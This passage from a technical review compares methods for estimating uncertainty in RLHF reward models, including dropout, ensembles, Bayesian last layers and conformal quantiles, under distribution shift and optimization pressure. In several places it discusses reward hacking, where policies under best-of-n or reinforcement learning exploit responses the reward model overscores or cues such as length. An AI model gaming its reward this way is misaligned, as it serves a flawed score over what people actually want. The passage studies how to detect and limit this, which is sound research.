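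Some of the variances are also noisier than others. The earlier formula for sampling noise gives a relative error of 53% for eight adapters and 32% for 20 masks or output networks, while the Bayesian last layer has no sampling error. Drawing more masks could reduce dropout's error with little extra compute, but reducing an adapter ensemble's error would require training more members.

*RewardUQ* doesn't report variation between training seeds, so small differences between its methods may be due to chance. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation in accuracy between reward models that differed only in their seeds was up to about 1.2 percentage points. The large effect of the backbone is easier to trust than the exact ranking of the methods, because it appears across several model sizes and datasets.

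### Predicting ratings, and predicting the variance directly

Pan and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on a different task, predicting numerical ratings instead of choices between two responses. All the methods started from the same reward model, based on Llama 3, and had output networks of the same size. The team measured each method's prediction error on the half of the test responses for which its estimated uncertainty was lowest.

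The table gives the mean squared error (MSE), where lower is better, and $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer: R² / MSE | UltraFeedback: R² / MSE | PKU-SafeRLHF: R² / MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 / 0.611 | 0.563 / 1.481 | 0.850 / 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.369 / 0.437 | 0.607 / 0.949 | 0.863 / 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 / 0.433 | 0.632 / 0.473 | 0.881 / 0.110 |
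| Evidential regression | 0.420 / 0.557 | 0.663 / 0.403 | 0.881 / 0.098 |
| Quantiles with conformal intervals | 0.543 / 0.387 | 0.794 / 0.383 | 0.985 / 0.013 |

On UltraFeedback, dropout's mean squared error (MSE) was twice the ensemble's. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, dropout had the lower MSE but also the lower $R^2$. The two measures can disagree because $R^2$ divides the error by the variance of the ratings in the chosen half. Dividing the MSE by $1-R^2$ recovers that variance, which was 0.53 for dropout's half and 0.92 for the ensemble's. So dropout's choices were easier to predict partly because their ratings were more alike.

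The methods also differ in their predictions, so a low error may come from more accurate average predictions as well as from better uncertainty estimates. Comparing each method's error on its chosen half with its error on all the responses would separate the two effects. The results don't include the spread across training runs. The test responses came from the same datasets as the training responses, so this experiment doesn't measure calibration under shift.

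Pan and colleagues' own method did best on every measure. It learns the quantiles of the ratings for each response, so the width of its interval mainly reflects how much ratings vary among similar responses, which is mostly aleatoric uncertainty. Evidential regression trains one network to predict a distribution over possible means and variances. It is meant to capture both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but a single error measure can't show whether it separates them.

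The task favours methods that predict aleatoric uncertainty because it measures errors against noisy ratings. Suppose ratings of response A have a variance of 1, and the model's estimate of their average has an error variance of 0.05. For response B, both variances are 0.2. The expected squared error is 1.05 for A and 0.4 for B, so a method should pick B to do well in this test. An ensemble with perfect epistemic variances would pick A. A is the safer choice when a policy optimizes the average reward, because disagreement among raters doesn't by itself make the model overestimate that average.

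Reward models that predict their own variance have another problem when they are trained on comparisons, because the votes on one pair don't determine that variance. *RewardUQ* explains that Gaussian noise in the rewards moves the preference probability towards 50%, as variance across an ensemble does. A smaller reward difference has the same effect, so the predicted variance depends on how the network generalizes from other pairs. *RewardUQ* classifies this variance as aleatoric and leaves models that predict it out of its comparison.

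In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues measure only prediction. They report less reward hacking in their abstract, but leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work and warn that severe shift during optimization could make the intervals unreliable.

### Dropout under optimization pressure

The gold-reward experiments of Coste, Yang, Zhang and their colleagues tested ensembles, Laplace approximations and last-layer uncertainty, but not dropout. *RewardUQ* trained no policies, and the earlier dropout studies it lists used the method to choose which data to label or to weight training pairs. The missing experiment would run best-of-n and reinforcement learning against a dropout reward model, with and without a penalty on its variance, and compare the gold rewards.

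The dropout formula for a linear output layer suggests what such an experiment might find. With a dropout rate of 10%, a feature with weight $w$ that differs by $\delta$ between two responses adds $w^2\delta^2/9$ to the variance. In the earlier example, one feature records citations and another records English. Suppose the citation feature has a weight of 0.5. The English feature never varied within a training pair, so weight decay drives its weight to zero. The standard deviation is then 0.17 for two responses that differ only in citations and zero for two that differ only in English, where the last-layer posterior gives 1.

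Dropout instead penalizes a response for depending on few features. If response A leads a reference response by 4 points because of one feature, the standard deviation of its lead is 1.33. If response B leads by 3 points because of nine features that contribute equally, its standard deviation is 0.33. Subtracting two standard deviations gives 1.33 for A and 2.33 for B. This penalty would help if policies usually exploited a single feature.

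However, a neural network can spread one misleading cue, such as length, over hundreds of hidden features, which would make the cue look well supported under dropout. If the candidates differed only in the amount of one feature, the standard deviation would always be a third of the lead, and subtracting it would leave their order unchanged.

Dropout in earlier layers can behave differently because its effects pass through the rest of the network. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that last-layer dropout clearly improves on an ordinary classifier's confidence but recovers only part of the benefit of full dropout or an ensemble. *RewardUQ* tested dropout only before the final layer, so full dropout in a language reward model might do better.

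### Classifiers under distribution shift

The best-known comparison under shift, Ovadia and colleagues' *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), tested classifiers. It compared dropout, ensembles, variational methods, temperature scaling, and last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference on image, text and ad-click data. The image tests used increasingly severe corruptions.

Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method under distribution shift. Good calibration on ordinary test data didn't reliably predict good calibration on shifted data, and temperature scaling in particular lost much of its advantage. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members appeared to be enough. Predictions on unfamiliar inputs were less uncertain with last-layer dropout than with full dropout.

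If the same is true of reward models, choosing settings by their calibration on validation data, as *RewardUQ* did, may not select the ones that work best on unfamiliar text. But several differences make it risky to apply the ranking of methods to reward models.

Experimenters who corrupt a photograph of a dog still know its correct label, but changing a response's style or language may change which response people prefer. Comparisons also carry less information than class labels. Hahami and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same hard label, which harms calibration. They suggest keeping the strength of each preference and training with the Brier score.

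Ovadia and colleagues also trained each ensemble member separately from random weights, whereas reward models usually start from one pretrained model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, sharing a pretrained model removed more than half of the disagreement between members. An ensemble of five reward models may therefore have a much smaller advantage over dropout than an ensemble of five independently trained classifiers.

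The source of the shift matters most for optimization. Blur and noise don't depend on a classifier's mistakes, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour responses that the reward model scores too highly. Afrin and Shihab find that the error that matters in such a search is the part that varies between responses and remains after the ensemble combines its scores.

One recent comparison outside classification also favours ensembles. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that disagreement between just two separately trained robot policies tracked their success rates much better than a last-layer Laplace approximation did. The approximation used only the diagonal of the Hessian, which Daxberger and colleagues had already found to work poorly, so the result is weaker evidence about last-layer methods that use the full Hessian.

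### Whether a larger model can replace an ensemble

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues challenged the standard explanation for these successes in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). They found that a single larger classifier could match an ensemble's improvements in uncertainty estimates and in accuracy under shift. An ensemble's performance on shifted data depended mostly on its performance on ordinary data, and diversity among its members didn't meaningfully improve its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs. If this holds for reward models, developers should use the extra compute to train one larger reward model. Later theory by Dern and colleagues supports this view.

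Eisenstein and colleagues' results on Reddit summaries allow a rough check. Their five 770-million-parameter reward models total 3.85 billion parameters, somewhat more than their single 3-billion-parameter model. In best-of-n, the five models with different backbones did about as well as the larger model, as Abe and colleagues would predict. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator scored this ensemble's policies 0.31 higher than the larger model's with the weaker KL penalty and 0.26 higher with the stronger one. Five small models that shared a backbone did not have this advantage.

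A larger model may therefore replace an ordinary fine-tuning ensemble but not one with independent backbones under strong optimization. The earlier caveats about KL divergence and the evaluator's training data apply here too.

These experiments concern the average reward, not whether disagreement between models contains information that a single model lacks. On that question, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results with language models are evidence against Abe and colleagues. Disagreement between independently trained models explained more of the variation in error than a single model's uncertainty about its own prediction did. But that model was no larger than the ensemble members, and a much larger one might explain as much.

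Larger reward models haven't reliably produced better uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* found that larger backbones were usually at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their confident mistakes declined more slowly than their confident correct predictions increased. A larger reward model can therefore make fewer mistakes overall and still show little uncertainty about those that remain.
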